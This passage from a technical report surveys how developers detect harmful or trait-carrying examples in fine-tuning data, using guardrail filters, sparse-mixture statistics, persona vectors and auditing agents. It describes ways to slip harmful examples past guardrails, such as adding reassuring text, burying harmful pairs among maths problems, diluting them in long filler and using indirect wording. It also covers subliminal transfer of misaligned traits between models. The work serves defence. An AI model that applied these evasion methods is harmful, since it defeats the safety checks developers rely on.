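These figures are limits for very large n, and real datasets need wider gaps. Donoho and Jin describe a case where detection is possible in theory, with √n harmful examples and r = 0.05. But even with ten billion scores, the expected excess at the theoretically best threshold is 2.29, below the approximate maximum of 2.50 for clean data.

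### Scores that do not follow a bell curve

Guardrail scores needn't be normally distributed, and harmful examples differ in how harmful they look. Cai and Wu (2018), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, derive the boundary for a much wider range of F and G. A rough version of their argument needs only counting. Take the score that a clean example exceeds with probability n^(−s), and suppose that G is n^γ times as dense as F there. About n^(1−s) clean examples score higher than this, along with n^(1−β+γ−s) harmful ones. There are two cases:

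- If s is below 1, the number of clean examples above the threshold varies by about n^((1−s)/2). The harmful ones are noticeable if they outnumber this variation, which requires β < 1/2 + γ − s/2.
- If s is above 1, hardly any clean example scores so high, and a few harmful ones are enough. This requires β < 1 + γ − s.

The developer may choose any s, so the boundary is the largest β that any choice of s allows. It depends on how much more common harmful examples are than clean ones in the most informative part of the range. The difference between their means can be a poor guide to this. Cai and Wu prove that when F is normal, higher criticism reaches the boundary for a broad class of G.

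Two of their special cases are relevant to screening. If the gap varies among harmful examples on the scale √(2 log n), only the largest gaps affect the boundary, so a few blatant examples can make a set detectable even when most of its harmful examples are mild. If G can produce scores that F never does, such as a score for an exact match to a known malicious string, a single such score proves that harm is present.

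Watermark detection is a test of these ideas on language models. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model adds to its word choices so that software can recognise the text. Human edits weaken it, because replaced tokens don't carry the pattern. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) treats edited text as a mixture of tokens with and without the pattern. The usual detectors add up a score for every token. In 400-token texts, replacing 5% of the tokens with synonyms cut one such detector's detection rate from 87.8% to 64.7%.

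Sums are also provably worse than necessary. In a text of n tokens, let n^(−p) be the share of tokens that still carry the pattern and n^(−q) the amount of randomness in the model's choice of each token, which limits how strong the pattern can be. The best possible test works when q + 2p < 1, but a sum works only when q + p < 1/2. If q is 0.4 and the text has 10,000 tokens, these limits correspond to about 6% of tokens carrying the pattern for the best test and 40% for a sum. A test related to higher criticism, which compares the whole distribution of p-values with the one expected by chance, reaches the better limit.

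### Knowing that harm is present without knowing where

In the simulation with a million scores, higher criticism can detect that the data contains harmful examples without identifying which ones they are. About 300 examples score above 3.5, and 233 of them are clean. Deleting all 300 would remove only 67 of the 1,000 harmful examples. Lowering the threshold to 2 would remove half of the harmful examples but would also discard more than 22,000 clean ones.

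Producing a mostly correct list of suspects requires a wider gap than detecting that harmful examples exist. If the threshold equals the typical harmful score, half of the harmful examples exceed it, along with roughly n^(1−r) clean ones. Since there are about n^(1−β) harmful examples, they make up most of the list only if r is greater than β. For 10 harmful examples among 10,000, this means a gap of about 3.7, while detection becomes possible in theory at about 2.1. Between those values, a developer can learn that the data contains harmful examples but can't reliably say which ones they are.

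Standard methods for selecting suspect examples have the same limitation. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the average share of harmless examples among those selected below a chosen level. When harmful examples are rare and mild, it does this by selecting very few examples. Donoho and Jin (2004) show that, when used to test whether any harm is present, the procedure has the same detection boundary as a test based on the highest score.

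Detection alone can still be useful. A developer can reject a supplier's whole delivery, run a slower, more accurate check, or have people read the highest-scoring examples. In the simulation, reading the 300 highest-scoring examples would turn up about 67 harmful ones, whereas 300 random examples would probably include none.

In *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, Kashtan and Kipnis (2023) combine both steps to look for a few human sentences in an article written by a language model. A second model measures how predictable each sentence is, and higher criticism combines the resulting p-values into one statistic. If the article as a whole is suspicious, the method reports every sentence with a p-value no larger than the one that maximizes this statistic.

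In one experiment, a human editor changed sentences in 18 biographies written by ChatGPT, and the higher criticism value rose in all 18. With Phi-2 as the measuring model, 12 of the edited articles were significant at the 5% level, but so were 3 of the 18 unedited ones, when about one would be expected by chance. With GPT-2, 6 edited articles and no unedited ones were significant. In a separate test on an edited article about Welsh corgis, the sentences flagged as suspect included the opening one, which the editor had not changed.

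### Where the assumptions fail

The calculations so far assume independent scores, but training data contains near-duplicates and groups of documents on the same subject. If every pair of scores among 10,000 examples had a correlation of 0.001, the standard error of the mean would be 3.3 times as large, and the z of 5 in the third dataset would fall to 1.5. Duplicates also distort a search for outliers, since one clean example that scores above 4 becomes ten outliers if the dataset contains ten copies. Removing duplicates first helps with both problems. According to Kashtan and Kipnis, higher criticism tolerates correlation between neighbouring items fairly well but can lose power under other kinds. They recommend setting the critical value from complete clean documents, which preserves the normal correlation.

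Heavy tails are more of a problem for the search than for the average. If clean scores follow a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values than a normal distribution with the same variance, about 17 of 10,000 clean examples score above 4, instead of 0.3. The five harmful examples from the first dataset would be hard to pick out among them. A developer who knows the true distribution can correct the p-values, but detection remains harder. By the formulas in Donoho and Jin's 2004 paper, finding 10 harmful examples among 10,000 under a Laplace distribution requires a gap of 3.3 standard deviations with higher criticism and 4.9 with the highest score alone. Under a normal distribution, both methods require 2.1.

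Developers have to estimate the clean distribution from data they trust. Under a normal distribution, only about one clean example in 32,000 scores above 4, so measuring that tail directly requires far more than 32,000 clean examples. Kashtan and Kipnis had only about a hundred reference sentences for most sentence lengths, so the smallest p-value they could obtain was about 0.01. A test on the smallest p-value alone, corrected for the number of sentences, was not significant for any of the 18 articles.

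Another option is to estimate the clean mean and spread from the suspect data itself. This works when harmful examples are rare, and Donoho and Jin do it in their 2015 review to compare gene activity in two types of leukaemia. Their p-value also depended on the calibration. It was about 0.00005 from a normal approximation and about 0.01 from shuffling the data. When harm is widespread, subtracting the dataset's own mean removes the shift that would have revealed the 5,000 harmful examples. Detecting them requires a separate clean sample that matches the suspect data in subject and style, because a harmless change of topic could also move the mean by 0.05.

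An adversary can choose G, and is therefore worse than any of these. Li, Ruan and colleagues measured the effect on watermarks. The detection rate fell to 64.7% when the editor replaced a random 5% of tokens, and to 30.2% when the editor replaced the 5% that carried the strongest watermark pattern.

Research on steganography, the hiding of messages in images and other media, deals with adversaries of this kind. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) describes a square-root law, under which a sender with four times as much cover material can hide a message twice as long at the same risk of detection. Similarly, the smallest number of harmful examples that the average training score can reveal grows with √n. According to *Steganographer Identification* (2019), theoretical work suggests that the sender's best strategy is likely to be either concentrating the message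 in as few images as possible or spreading it as thinly as possible. A developer can prepare for both by testing the average and the outliers, each with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, so that the combined rate is at most 5%.

Neither test helps if the attacker can query the guardrail model and rewrite harmful examples until they score like clean ones. G is then the same as F, and no amount of data makes the mixture detectable from these scores. A different measurement might still separate the examples. Kotekal (*Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*, 2021) extends Cai and Wu's results to measurements with several components and warns that reducing them to one number can discard information that detection needs. If a developer keeps a separate score for each category of harm, or also measures each example's gradient, the attacker has to match clean examples on more measurements.

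## Filtering examples one at a time

A developer who has scored every example can use the scores to filter the data. The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Run a guardrail model on each prompt together with its response, and take the probability it gives to "unsafe" as the score.
2. Choose a threshold.
3. Drop every example that scores above it.
4. Train on the rest.

The guardrail needs both the prompt and the response as input. If it classifies prompts alone, it will flag harmful requests that are followed by refusals, and the filter will remove the examples that teach a model to refuse.

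A lower threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) ran each safety monitor on 10,000 ordinary user prompts and set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of them. A threshold for a 0.1% rate would depend on the ten highest-scoring prompts, so it would be much less certain.

### What a few missed examples can do

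One experiment in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* measures the damage done by harmful examples that a filter misses. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on PureBad, a dataset of only harmful examples. They then repeated the training after removing every example a guardrail flagged. They used two guardrails, Granite Guardian from IBM and Llama Guard from Meta.

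In some runs, they first added a short reassuring text to every harmful response. They wrote one text to mislead Granite Guardian and another to mislead Llama Guard. The safety scores in the table are the percentages of responses that GPT-4o judged safe on AdvBench and HEx-PHI, two collections of harmful requests.

| Training data | Harmful examples missed | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
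| None (original model) | – | 90.19% | 75.45% |
| PureBad, no filter | – | 3.27% | 4.85% |
| Filtered by Granite Guardian-3.1-2B | 3% | 79.23% | 56.36% |
| Filtered by Llama Guard-3-8B | 18% | 56.35% | 40.61% |
| Reassuring text added, filtered by Granite Guardian-3.1-2B | 34% | 14.81% | 3.63% |
| Reassuring text added, filtered by Llama Guard-3-8B | 22% | 26.92% | 19.09% |

*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that PureBad has 100 examples, so a filter with a 3% miss rate leaves about three of them. Training made ten passes through the data, and three examples seen ten times each lowered the AdvBench score by 11 points. When the filter left about 34 examples of the altered data, it made no difference on HEx-PHI, where the result was 3.63% with or without it.

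Llama Guard missed about 18 plain examples and about 22 with reassuring text, but the AdvBench score was less than half as high with the reassuring text. About four extra missed examples probably can't explain the whole difference, so the damage may also depend on which examples get through.

In these runs, every example that got past the filter was harmful. For a more realistic test, the researchers replaced 5% of a set of maths problems with PureBad examples. Filtering with Granite Guardian raised the AdvBench score from 4.23% to 55.19%. At a 3% miss rate, only about 0.16% of the filtered data would be harmful, but the score was still lower than in the run where all the remaining data was harmful. The missed examples may not have caused the whole drop, because even benign data can weaken a model's refusals, and the maths training may have done so here.

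Trusted safe examples can make up for some of what a filter misses. When the researchers added them to plain PureBad, the AdvBench score was 68.65% without a filter and 99.23% with one.

The effect of the reassuring texts varied between guardrails. The table shows the miss rates on PureBad.

| Guardrail | Plain examples | Text aimed at Granite Guardian | Text aimed at Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
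| Llama Guard-3-1B | 15% | 13% | 37% |
| Llama Guard-3-8B | 18% | 19% | 22% |
| Granite Guardian-3.1-2B | 3% | 34% | 16% |
| Granite Guardian-3.1-8B | 3% | 22% | 13% |
| Granite Guardian-3.2-5B | 3% | 14% | 12% |

The three Granite models have the same miss rate on plain examples, but the smallest is by far the easiest to mislead. A developer who tested them only on plain examples might choose the smallest because it is the cheapest to run.

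### Harmful passages inside longer examples

An attacker can also hide a harmful question and answer among harmless ones. An and colleagues built examples with two, three, five or seven questions, one harmful and the rest school maths problems. Two guardrails, Granite Guardian-3.0-8B and ShieldGemma-9B, blocked substantially fewer of these examples than of the harmful pairs alone, whether the harmful pairs came from PureBad or from a larger dataset called BeaverTails. If all pairs are equally long, the harmful one makes up half of a two-question example but only a seventh of a seven-question one. The researchers call this a stress test and don't claim that it evades every detector.

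They also tested the effect of training on such examples by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths data without a filter, using two-question examples for the harmful part. The attack success rate was 81.2% when every example contained a harmful pair, 51.5% when 5% did, and 31.8% when 1% did. The hidden pairs may not account for all of the 31.8%, because the same model had an attack success rate of 20.5% after fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue summaries.

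In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured the effect of surrounding text over a much wider range of lengths. They placed short harmful prompts or responses inside neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 guardrails, counting strict and loose settings of the same model separately. The table shows the percentage of harmful texts that four of the guardrails detected.

| Guardrail | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
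|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |

When texts were 32,768 words long, ShieldGemma-9B labelled all of them safe, including the harmful ones. Its false-alarm rate was therefore 0%, so a developer who looked only at that rate would think the model worked better on longer texts.

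Harm could be harder to detect in longer texts because the harmful passage is a smaller share of the text or because guardrails work worse on long inputs. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues made control texts that repeated the harmful passage until they reached the required length. Between the shortest and longest texts, average detection fell from 85% to 68% on the controls and from 76% to 25% on the texts with neutral filler. Most of the loss on the texts with filler therefore comes from diluting the harmful passage.

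To look for the cause, the researchers measured attention inside six guardrails. Attention is the set of weights a model uses to combine information from different tokens. At the point where the guardrail decides, attention on the harmful passage was three to five times smaller in the longest texts than in the shortest. The margin by which the guardrail favored "unsafe" over "safe" shrank along with it.

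One remedy is to split long examples into chunks and score each chunk separately. Chen and colleagues based chunk size on text length and report a 22% improvement in the average performance of the six guardrails. However, chunking can increase false alarms. If an example has 16 chunks, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, and one flagged chunk is enough to drop the example, the filter drops about 15% of harmless examples of that length. Chunking can also miss harm that is visible only when several chunks are read together. An and colleagues and *Shape it Up!* both propose finer remedies that work on tokens.

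### Indirect wording

Guardrails also miss harmful requests that don't state their aim openly. Karne prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the intent the same. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the indirect versions, 77% of the direct ones and 94% of the blunt ones. Another guardrail, WildGuard, flagged 54%, 88% and 99%. Karne tested prompts without responses. A harmful response in a training example may make the aim clearer, so a filter that checks both the prompt and the response could do better.

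AUROC, a common summary statistic, does not reveal this weakness. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. WildGuard had a high AUROC of 0.96 on the indirect requests but missed 46% of them at the chosen threshold. A filter has to operate at one threshold, so a developer should ask for the miss rate at that threshold.

Lowering the threshold helps only somewhat. Karne looked at 344 requests that the protected model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. Even with thresholds that allowed 10% false alarms, the guardrails missed more than a third of these on average.

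Dropping every example that either of two monitors flagged also didn't help much. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best single guardrail missed 153 of the 344, while the best pair missed 108. But the pair had a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, and at that rate the single guardrail missed only 116.

### Most flags can be false

When harmful examples are rare, even an accurate guardrail produces mostly false flags. Suppose 100 of 100,000 examples are harmful, the miss rate is 3% and the false-alarm rate is 1%. The guardrail flags 97 harmful examples and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about one flag in eleven is correct. The table shows how this changes with the number of harmful examples.

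| Harmful examples in 100,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Harmful examples left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 97 | 999 | 9% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 970 | 990 | 49% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 9,700 | 900 | 92% | 300 |

A false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic, perhaps slightly optimistic. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%. At that rate, the dataset with 100 harmful examples would have about 1,830 false flags, and one flag in twenty would be correct.

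This is often acceptable for a filter, because the developer loses about 1% of the harmless data and keeps only three harmful examples. But a miss rate of 34% would leave 34 harmful examples, well above a tolerance of 10.

The same flags are weak evidence against a customer. A clean dataset of 100,000 examples would produce about 1,000 flags, compared with 1,096 for the one with 100 harmful examples. Chance variation is about 32 flags, so a provider that knew the false-alarm rate exactly could notice the difference. But a clean dataset on a slightly more sensitive subject, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, would produce 1,100 flags.

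Reviewing 1,096 flags by hand takes about 18 hours at one minute each. A developer can instead run a slower, more accurate check on the flagged examples and restore the ones it clears, but this also restores some harmful ones. If the second check misses 5% of the 97 flagged harmful examples, about five return to the training data, raising the number of harmful examples left there from three to about eight.

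### The useful data lost

False alarms don't fall evenly across subjects. The guardrail examined in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) blocked between 76% and 81% of harmless texts that were deliberately hard to tell from harmful ones. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 harmless examples are of this kind, say questions about poisons from a toxicology course, and the guardrail flags 78% of them and 1% of the rest. The overall false-alarm rate is only 1.8%, but dropping the flagged examples removes 780 of the 1,000 questions about poisons. A developer can find such losses by counting the dropped examples in each subject.

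Filtering may cause a negligible loss in performance on subjects that rarely resemble harmful material. In the maths experiment in *Shape it Up!*, the model trained on filtered data solved 34.65% of test problems, compared with 32.98% for the model trained on unfiltered data.

Filtering can remove useful data even when an example is flagged correctly. If the filter removes a seven-question example because one question-answer pair is harmful, six good maths problems are lost too. The loss can be larger in pretraining, where documents may be many thousands of words long.

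Some methods drop a fixed share of the data instead of using a threshold. *DataShield* (2026) ranks examples by how much they are likely to weaken a model's safety and, following earlier work, removes the riskiest 20%. If only 10 of 10,000 examples were harmful, it would still discard 2,000, and at least 1,990 of those would be harmless. Removing a fixed share doesn't guarantee safety either. In one *DataShield* experiment, the attack success rate rose from 12.75% before fine-tuning to 60% after fine-tuning on the filtered data.

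### Testing a filter with planted examples

Developers can't measure the miss rate on a customer's data, because they don't know which examples are harmful. They can measure it on harmful examples that they plant themselves:

1. Collect harmful examples in every category that the filter should catch, and write some new ones.
2. Prepare several forms of each: alone, inside longer harmless examples, in indirect wording, and with reassuring text.
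3. Mix them into harmless data that resembles the customer's, and keep a record of where they are.
4. Run the filter exactly as it will run in use, with the threshold already fixed.
5. Count the misses for each form and category, and the false alarms for each subject and length.
6. Remove all planted examples before training the customer's model.

Testing on new examples is important because guardrails can do much better on familiar ones. Young (2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,445 prompts. The best overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of the prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of the new ones. The guardrail may have been trained on prompts similar to those in the benchmarks, or the new prompts may have been harder.

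For the longer examples, the developer should vary the length, the position of the harmful passage and the subject of the surrounding text. Chen and colleagues placed passages at five positions, from the beginning to the end, and surrounded them with either random or related text. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) also varied how much of the text was harmful and how explicit the harm was. The developer should also run the filter on the surrounding text alone, since that text may be what triggers a flag on a long example. Chen and colleagues removed any surrounding text that a guardrail flagged, which makes misses easier to interpret but would make a filter's false-alarm rate look too low.

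An average miss rate over all forms can be misleading. Suppose a test contains 900 plain examples, of which the filter misses 3%, and 100 with reassuring text, of which it misses 34%. The average miss rate is 6.1%, but an attacker who uses only the second form gets 34% of the examples through. The difference was larger in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), where one filter, at the same threshold, blocked all of 100 harmful requests when they carried a known attack string and none when they were rewritten as fluent prose.

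Reporting miss rates by form and category requires many planted examples. Granite Guardian missed three of 100 examples on PureBad, which is compatible with a true miss rate from 0.6% to 8.5% at 95% confidence. To show that a miss rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 examples with no misses. Showing this for each combination of four forms and 11 categories would take about 13,200 examples. A smaller test can still reveal large weaknesses, since 20 examples are enough to distinguish a miss rate of 3% from one of 50%.

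The results can also help improve the guardrail. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, along with harmless requests that varied in the same way. On requests that the protected model would answer, detection rose from 24% to 89%. Training on harmless prompts that only look harmful, a more obvious way to reduce false alarms, taught the guardrail to discount indirect phrasing. A developer who retrains a guardrail on planted examples needs new ones for the next test, because results on the old ones no longer show how the guardrail handles unfamiliar harm.

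## Checking the whole dataset when no single example looks harmful

A filter that scores examples one at a time can't find a pattern that exists only across many of them. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 lists of ten random numbers, and 11% of the numbers end in 7, where 10% would be normal. Each list has an average of 1.1 such numbers instead of 1.0, a difference too small to notice in a single list. The whole dataset has about 11,000 instead of 10,000, an excess of more than ten standard deviations. Someone who knew to count final sevens across the dataset would easily find the excess, but a guardrail model scores each list separately, and no single list looks unsafe.

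Training adds up the gradients from all the examples, so it can pick up a pattern that no reader sees in any single example. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports that defences that examine examples individually have known limits of this kind.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from text that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the design:

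1. Researchers instruct one copy of a language model, the teacher, to love cats and think about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter drops every answer that is badly formatted or contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a second copy, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

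The student often names the teacher's animal. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The filter had removed every word about animals, leaving only a slight shift in which numbers the teacher chose. Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to find the trait in such data, and also put the data in a model's prompt instead of training the model on it. Neither method revealed the trait, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026). Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect.

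Harmful traits can pass to a student in the same way. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad answers in one narrow area, which made it give misaligned answers in others too. Teachers made this way then answered harmless prompts on many subjects, and a second model removed any answers that looked misaligned. The table shows how often students trained on the remaining answers gave coherent but misaligned answers. The rate was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

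| How the student learned | Prompts on many subjects | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Writing its own answers, with the teacher scoring each token | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Some of the 57.6% could come from subtly bad advice that the filter missed. That is less likely for the maths problems, where the rate was still almost four times that of the original model. In the second row, the student trained only on its own text, and the teacher supplied the probability it would have given to each token the student chose. Filtering misaligned answers out of that text made no difference either, so the safety of such training depends on the teacher as well as on the text.

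### Why the teacher and student usually share a base model

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a student that starts from the same parameters the teacher had before it acquired the trait. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), the theorem guarantees that the student's first training step has a positive component in the direction the teacher moved, but doesn't guarantee this for later steps or when the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point.

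Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, derive a similar result for a trait that consists of a vector Δ added to the teacher's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A student that learns to match the teacher's predictions takes a first step in the direction

FΔ

where F, the Fisher matrix, describes how strongly each possible change to the vector would affect the model's predictions on the training text. The component of this step along Δ is proportional to ΔᵀFΔ, which can never be negative. Unless Δ has no effect at all on how the model continues number lists, training on such lists moves the student towards the trait.

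The argument relies on Δ having the same meaning in both models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction to love cats affects the teacher much like adding a single vector, and that the student learns a closely aligned vector. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote its number lists, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Other models represent the same concepts differently. Adding the vectors for various traits to OLMo made it worse at predicting number lists that Qwen, a different model, had written under the same traits.

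The link between cats and certain numbers seems to be an accident of the model's parameters. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the parameters and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise should weaken any meaningful association, but it made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

A developer can therefore lower the risk, but not rule it out, by training on data from an unrelated model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover many subjects. Choosing examples from an existing dataset because they agree with a hidden instruction can also produce effects in several models.

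### Whether a few tokens carry the effect

Schrodi and colleagues found much of the signal in divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different favourite animals would choose different numbers. Masking the loss on these tokens largely suppressed subliminal learning.

Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* that divergence tokens make up about 10% of the data. They also scored tokens with an influence function, which estimates how much each one contributes to the trait. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on only the top tenth of tokens by this score, it acquired as strong a preference for dogs as it did from the whole dataset. That top tenth contained only 20% of the divergence tokens, so the two methods select quite different tokens.

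Removing whole examples was less reliable. It worked for dogs in the Qwen model but had almost no effect on most animals in an OLMo model. The signal may be in a few tokens spread across many examples, so averaging over each example would hide it. Finding divergence tokens also requires several comparison teachers with different traits, which a provider that receives an unknown dataset doesn't have.

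An experiment without a teacher model suggests the signal needn't be limited to a few tokens. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B on numbers from an ordinary random number generator. They estimated how much each number pushed the model towards answering "elephant", then masked the loss on the 27% that pushed hardest against it. The share of "elephant" answers rose from 17% in the original model to 80%, while masking a random 27% left it almost unchanged.

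They then divided the numbers into ten groups by this estimate and masked one group at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1% to 50% across the groups, so the middle of the ranking mattered too. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model, so a fixed list of suspicious numbers would not work.

A comparison by Chen and colleagues may explain why these experiments use thousands of examples when so few tokens can be enough. They trained a student on the same text in two ways. With the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a few hundred lists were enough to recover the trait vector almost exactly. With only the tokens sampled from the teacher, recovery remained well below this even after tens of thousands of lists.

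The difference comes from sampling noise. Directions that barely affect the number lists are the hardest to learn, because the student has to amplify a weak signal and amplifies the noise with it. By their formulas, the error in fully recovering a direction is about

1/√(λN)

where N is the number of tokens and λ the direction's strength in F. A direction with a hundredth of the strength needs a hundred times as many tokens for the same accuracy. A limit on dataset size therefore offers some protection when the student trains on sampled text, but much less when it trains on the teacher's full probabilities.

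### Conditions that hide the effect from a test

Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate matrix sizes and vanished when they trained all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also found that preferences did not transfer under full fine-tuning in three models. These results are only partly reassuring, because LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning services.

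The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, also affects how often a trait appears. The model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. A provider that tests a fine-tuned model under its own standard prompt could easily miss a trait that the customer can bring out with a different prompt.

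Finding no effect in one setup is also weak evidence about others. Hu and colleagues found traits in datasets that had no visible effect on the student. The effect appeared when they added tokens to the student's system prompt or trained only its embedding matrix, which converts tokens into vectors.

### Projecting a dataset onto a persona vector

A developer can measure a dataset for an unwanted trait before training. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed a method for this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reconstructs the "evil" vector from 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful responses. The researchers dropped incoherent pairs and those that didn't show the trait, averaged the activations over the tokens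 of each kind of response, and subtracted one average from the other.

The projection difference then compares each training response with the one the model would have written itself. Let yᵢ be the training response to prompt xᵢ, yᵢ′ the model's own response, a(x, y) the average activation over the response tokens, and v the persona vector scaled to length 1. The score of one example is

dᵢ = (a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ′)) · v

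and the score of the dataset is the mean of all the dᵢ. Subtracting the model's own response matters because a question about a murder trial may raise the "evil" projection of any answer, including a harmless one.

The persona vectors paper reports that the measure can flag both problematic datasets and problematic individual examples. As with guardrail scores, the dataset average is more useful when many examples show the trait faintly, and individual scores are more useful when a few show it strongly.

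The measure requires one generated response per example and no gradients. But it can detect only traits chosen in advance, and it may miss subliminal data. Hadley and Gultepe tested number lists generated by teachers with an added vector. They found no correlation between that vector and the original model's activations on the lists, but they did find one with the average gradients. *Concept Influence* (2026) combines concept vectors with gradients and reports that this improves accuracy.

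One vector also gives a limited picture during training. *Trait-space Monitoring* measured how far models moved along the "evil" direction during fine-tuning. This movement was a substantial warning signal, but a monitor that followed several traits balanced misses and false alarms better.

### Recovering a hidden instruction

Hu and colleagues developed a dataset check, called SALVE, that doesn't require the developer to guess the trait. If a teacher wrote the data under a hidden instruction, then that instruction should make the data more probable than any other instruction would. SALVE searches for it without changing the model's parameters:

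1. Train 128 artificial token vectors, placed where the system prompt would be, so that the model predicts the dataset as well as possible.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes it put these vectors into words.
3. Generate many candidate sentences, and keep the ones that most improve the model's predictions on 256 examples from the dataset.
4. Add further sentences in the same way, and return the best prompt found.

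SALVE recovered 20 prompts from number lists generated by teacher models that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of them named the right animal. An earlier method that also has the model put trained vectors into words got 17 right, while seven other prompt-search methods never succeeded. SALVE also recovered descriptions of the hidden trait from real preference data that the researchers had selected to make models flattering or misaligned.

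In the number tests, the teacher generated the whole dataset under a single instruction. The average loss was 0.516 with Qwen's default prompt and 0.410 with the true instruction. If only 1% of a dataset came from such a teacher, the true instruction would reduce the average loss by only about 0.001, and the search would probably return a prompt that describes the other 99%. A developer who receives data from several sources should therefore check each source separately.

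### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that investigates a fine-tuning job with software tools. Egler and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to the training dataset and to the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent could read examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, send both models the same question, run Python code and test the models on 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt those requests to patterns it found in the data. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

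The researchers tested it on eight attacks from earlier research and five benign fine-tuning jobs, with 20 audits of each. OpenAI's moderation model flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets. It flagged examples in two, both of which included material from an ordinary public dataset that triggers many flags by itself. In one of these two, 1% of the examples were adversarial, and the model flagged none of them.

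| What the agent could use | Attacks detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| The standard harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The dataset | 23.1% |
| The dataset and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| The same, plus the standard harmful requests | 35.6% |
| The same, plus harmful requests adapted to the data | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

Comparing the two models was almost useless when the agent hadn't seen the data. Many of the attacked models misbehave only when a request has a particular form, which the agent can learn from the examples.

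The 56.2% detection rate is less certain than it looks because a 1% false-alarm rate is just one false alarm in 100 audits of benign jobs, and those audits covered only five models. If no false alarms are allowed, detection with all tools falls to 6.2%, while the agent with the dataset, both models and adapted requests still detects 45.3%. Some of the false alarms reflected a real change, since benign fine-tuning had slightly weakened the model's refusals.

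Subliminal learning had the lowest detection rate of the eight attacks. When the agent did catch it, this was often because it mistook the request to reply with "just the numbers" for a trick to bypass safety rules. The agent had no tool for examining activations. Adding one would be useful, because Hadley and Gultepe cite work in which comparing activations before and after subliminal training revealed the implanted trait.

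An audit that used only the dataset and questions to both models detected 20.3% of attacks. It took a few minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120. Running the audit ten times and having another agent review the results and investigate further raised detection to 50.7%, or 49.4% without any false alarms. That costs at least $10 per job, still under a tenth of the price of the fine-tuning. Using the fuller set of tools also costs more than $1.

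### When to compare models
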